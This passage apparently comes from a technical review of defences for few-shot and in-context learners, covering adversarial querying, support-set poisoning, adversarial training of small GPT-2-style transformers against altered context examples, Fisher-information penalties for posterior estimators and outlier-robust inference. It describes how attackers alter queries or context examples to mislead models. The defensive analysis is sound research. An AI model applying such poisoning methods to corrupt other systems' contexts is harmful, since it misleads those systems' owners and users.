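The attacker here knows the defended model's weights. Running PGD with 20 random restarts lowered R2D2's accuracy only slightly further, to 30.3%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky starting point. On CIFAR-FS, though, accuracy was 46.6% with 20 restarts and 44.8% with a single run. The best of 20 attempts shouldn't do worse than one attempt on the same model and images, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

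The loss of 15 to 18 points on clean images is large. One of the reviewers in NeurIPS's *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2020), the conference's published reviews of the paper, argued that it makes the method less useful in practice. Another suggested averaging clean and attacked accuracy, which gives 44.7% for the defended R2D2 and 36.5% for the undefended one. That average assumes an attack on every second query. If all errors are equally costly, the defended model does better overall only when attackers alter more than about 32% of the queries, since

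57.9(1 − p) + 31.5p = 73.0(1 − p) gives p ≈ 0.32

An owner who fears a few very harmful errors might accept the cost at a much lower rate of attack.

With one image per class, the benefit almost disappears on *mini*ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 20.6% for R2D2, 18.4% for MetaOptNet and 17.7% for Prototypical Networks. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would score 20% on the usual five-class tasks, whatever the attack.

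Alternatives that need less computation did worse than adversarial querying. Goldblum and colleagues took a MAML model with standard training and used adversarial training only when adapting it to each new task, which raised its accuracy under attack from 0.03% to 1.55%. They also trained R2D2's feature extractor on adversarial images without episodes, then attached the few-shot classifier. This gave 39.1% accuracy on clean images and 25.3% under attack, both worse than with adversarial querying. On CIFAR-FS, cleaning the images with DefenseGAN gave 35.2% on clean images and 28.1% under attack, compared with 69.3% and 44.8% for adversarial querying.

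Accuracy also depends on how much of the network adapts. Goldblum and colleagues trained MAML with adversarial querying and found that letting it adapt only its last layer raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 25.2%. They conclude that few-shot learners are most robust when the feature extractor stays fixed.

### Does protecting queries also protect the support set?

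Adversarial querying never trains on poisoned support sets, and Goldblum and colleagues attack only queries. But it might also help against support attacks on learners that use class means, because these learners process support and query images with the same embedding.

A sufficiently stable embedding blocks an attack on the query alone or on the support set alone. In the earlier example, with class A at 0 and class B at 4, suppose training ensures that no change within the budget can move an image by more than 1.9. An altered query from A can then reach 1.9 at most, which is still on A's side of the midpoint at 2. If the attacker alters the support set instead, neither class mean can move by more than 1.9, however many images they control. The midpoint then stays between 0.1 and 3.9, so clean queries at 0 and 4 still get the right labels.

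The argument has two limits. First, adversarial querying trains the model to classify query images correctly under PGD attack, which doesn't guarantee a limit on how far an attack can move an image's embedding. Second, the argument applies only where support images influence the classifier solely through the shared embedding. In CNAPs, they also pass through a set encoder that computes the FiLM parameters. Adversarial querying would give that encoder only clean images, so it could remain as fragile as before. To protect it, the system's owner would need to train on poisoned support sets.

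Goldblum and colleagues also tried perturbing the support images during training. The table shows MAML's percentage accuracy on 5-shot tasks, again with attacks on queries only.

| Perturbed during training | *mini*ImageNet, clean | *mini*ImageNet, attacked | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3 | 0.03 | 97.1 | 82.3 |
| Queries | 33.5 | 23.1 | 97.3 | 95.9 |
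| Queries and support | 30.0 | 22.6 | 95.6 | 77.7 |

Perturbing the support images during training didn't improve robustness, and on Omniglot it made the model more fragile than one with no defence. Several NeurIPS reviewers asked why and were not satisfied with the reply. Part of the reason may be that the model had learned to adapt to perturbed images but received clean ones in the test. When Goldblum and colleagues perturbed the support images at test time too, accuracy on attacked Omniglot queries rose to 95.7%.

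These results are sometimes relevant to the wrong question. They show that perturbing support images is a poor way to protect queries, but they don't show how well it protects against a poisoned support set. The direct counterpart to adversarial querying would perturb the support set to spoil predictions on clean queries:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x*, g_θ(D_S + δ)), y* ) ]

The 2021 workshop paper by Oldewage and colleagues is closer to this aim. It proposes a form of adversarial training for few-shot classifiers and reports that it significantly improves robustness to both poisoning and evasion. This would make it the broader defence, but a summary of the result isn't enough to support that claim. Any loss of clean accuracy matters particularly, given how much adversarial querying loses.

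### Training transformers on altered examples

There is direct evidence that adversarial training can protect the adaptation step in transformers that learn regression from their context. Anwar and colleagues trained 8-layer GPT-2-style models on contexts in which an attacker had altered one or three of the 40 examples. For each training task, they drew a random target value and ran five steps of gradient search on the current model to find examples that pushed its prediction towards that value. They then trained the model to return the true answer despite these altered examples.

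Training on altered contexts for all 500,000 steps gave similar robustness to training for 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 steps on altered contexts. An owner can therefore add this defence to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Training against three altered examples also gave substantial robustness against seven, especially for attacks on features or on features and labels together. The paper is not quite consistent here, because one graph's caption attributes some of the robustness against seven to training on a single altered example. Protection carried over less well between types of attack. Models trained against altered labels became only modestly more robust to altered features, and vice versa. Training against altered features did protect well against attacks on features and labels together, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers in each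 example are features.

Training on altered labels reduced clean accuracy moderately, and training on altered features reduced it very little. The task itself doesn't require any loss. If an attacker alters seven of the 40 examples, any linear rule that fits at least 33 of the 40 exactly must fit at least 26 clean ones. Twenty clean examples are normally enough to determine the 20 weights, so the rule must be the correct one. The same argument works for up to ten altered examples. Trying every set of seven would mean checking more than 18 million combinations, but it would never reduce accuracy on clean data. The loss that Anwar and colleagues measured therefore comes from what the transformer learned, or from how they trained it.

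This defence was tested against a white-box attack, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the support-set detector. But the attack was another gradient search, which can make a model look more robust than it is, as the earlier results on tabular data showed. Anwar and colleagues also warn against reading too much into success on a task as simple as linear regression. Real tables and photographs have noisy labels and no exact rule, so a model can't identify a false example by checking whether it fits perfectly.

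Sasnauskas and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. They trained a decision-pretrained transformer together with an attacker. The attacker falsified rewards, and the transformer learned to find the best action anyway. In bandit tasks, the resulting agent outperformed standard methods and methods designed for corrupted rewards. It did similarly well when the attacker could adapt to the agent's past actions. Here too, the attackers were learned, so the results don't show how the agent would perform against the strongest possible attack.

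### Penalising sensitivity in posterior estimators

Adversarial training has to search for an attack at every step. For neural posterior estimation (NPE), Gloeckler and colleagues avoid the search by penalising the Fisher information I(x), which measures how quickly the estimated posterior changes with the observation x. Their training loss is

E[ −log q(θ | x) ] + β E[ tr I(x) ]

The trace, tr I(x), is the sum of the eigenvalues of I(x). The largest eigenvalue sets the worst damage that a small change can do. No eigenvalue is negative, so the largest can't exceed the trace, and a small trace limits the damage in every direction at once. It is also simple to estimate, because

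tr I(x) = E[ ‖∇_x log q(θ | x)‖² ]

where θ comes from the network's own estimate. The developers draw a few values of θ, compute the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the data, and average its squared length. They never need the full matrix, which for the 784-pixel digit task would have more than 600,000 entries.

The penalty made the estimates more robust, but training took about four times as long as standard NPE and the posteriors became broader. The earlier example of a single reading, with a standard normal prior and noise of variance 0.01, shows why. If the network outputs a normal distribution with mean ax and variance v, the penalty equals βa²/v, and the total loss (apart from a constant) is

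½ log v + [ (1 − a)² + (0.01 + 2β)a² ] / 2v

This is the loss that ordinary NPE would have if the instrument's noise had variance 0.01 + 2β. The penalty therefore trains the network as if the instrument were less precise than it is. With β = 0.015, the noise's effective standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the posterior becomes almost twice as wide. Raising the reading by 0.1 then causes a divergence of about 0.12 instead of 0.5.

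In this example, the standard loss already leads to the exact posterior, so the network had no error to correct. The penalty makes it robust by making it learn less from unmanipulated data. In harder tasks, where the network's answers are needlessly erratic, the penalty might remove errors as well as information. But it doesn't distinguish between them, so a stable estimate isn't necessarily closer to the exact posterior. The Fisher information also describes only small changes, so a low trace at ordinary observations doesn't limit the effect of a distant outlier.

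### Putting adversarial rows into the context

A user can try to make a tabular foundation model more robust without changing its weights. Djilani and colleagues' method, adversarial in-context learning, gradually replaces rows of the context with adversarially altered rows that keep their correct labels. On the credit data, it raised robust accuracy under query attacks from 9.9% to 41.2%.

The starting figure differs slightly from the paper's other two, 8.5% and 9.0%. This may be because they come from different runs, since the contexts and the genetic search both involve chance. The difference is much smaller than the 31-point gain.

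An adversarially trained specialised model reached 81.5% on the same data, so changing the context recovers less than half of what conventional adversarial training can achieve. The comparison may overstate the success of both defences, because robust accuracy here counts only rows whose true label is positive, and a model that labelled every row positive would score 100%. The 81.5% is also higher than the best score on clean rows in the main comparison, which was 70.2%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models labelling more rows positive.

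The defence uses almost the same method as the swap attack, which also puts correctly labelled adversarial examples into the support set. In the class-mean example, class A's mean is at 5 and class B's is at −1 after a swap attack, so a clean query from A at 0 gets the wrong label, but an altered query from A at 5 gets the right one. The same change to the support set therefore makes the system better at classifying attacked images and worse at classifying ordinary ones. TabPFNv2 may avoid much of this trade-off because it relies on the few context rows most relevant to each query, so it can use clean rows for clean queries and altered rows for altered ones.

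The attacks in this test change only the queries, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would resist a poisoned context. The defence might even make poisoning harder to notice, because the owner has filled the context with unusual rows.

### Limiting what outliers can do

Two methods from 2026 for posterior estimation with contaminated data come with mathematical guarantees. One, by Khoo and colleagues, changes the input to a trained NPE network without changing the network itself. NPE often takes a short summary of the dataset as input instead of the raw values. The method looks for a summary whose typical simulated data lie as close as possible to the observed data, and gives the network that summary.

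The guarantee depends on the method's measure of closeness, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two datasets through the averages of a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, replacing a share s of a distribution can change it by an MMD of at most √2 · s, wherever the false points lie. With one false reading in 100, the limit is about 0.014 whether the reading is off by 5 or by 5 million, whereas a single false reading can shift an ordinary average by any amount.

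Choosing the summary robustly requires an extra optimization for each dataset, so inference is no longer a single forward pass, although the network needs no retraining. The guarantee covers only the summary, so this defence won't correct the network's answer if the network handles a plausible summary badly.

Bharti and colleagues instead replace the likelihood, which gives a distant point unlimited influence on ordinary Bayesian inference. They use a weighted form of score matching, which judges a parameter value by the slope of the log-density at each data point. The weights shrink as points move away from the bulk of the data. This leads to a generalised posterior of the form

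p(θ) exp( −n b L(θ) )

where L is the average weighted loss over n data points and b sets how strongly the data count. With a suitable choice of network, the method is also faster than neural likelihood estimation because it doesn't need Markov chain Monte Carlo for each new dataset.

For a normal density with mean θ and variance σ², the squared slope of the log density at a point x is (x − θ)²/σ⁴. The difference between its values for two means grows linearly with x. If the weight falls like 1/x², the weighted difference shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the means, so a wildly wrong reading has almost no effect on which mean the method selects.

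The proof covers a small share of contamination at an arbitrary point. It doesn't rule out damage from many small changes, because points near the bulk of the data keep nearly their full weight. In the earlier example with 100 readings, an attacker who moves every reading by 0.3 shifts the ordinary posterior mean by three posterior standard deviations, and no reading stands out enough for the weights to reduce its influence much. The method also changes the target of inference, so even on clean data the generalised posterior usually differs from the exact Bayesian one. Down-weighting genuine extreme values can also discard useful information.
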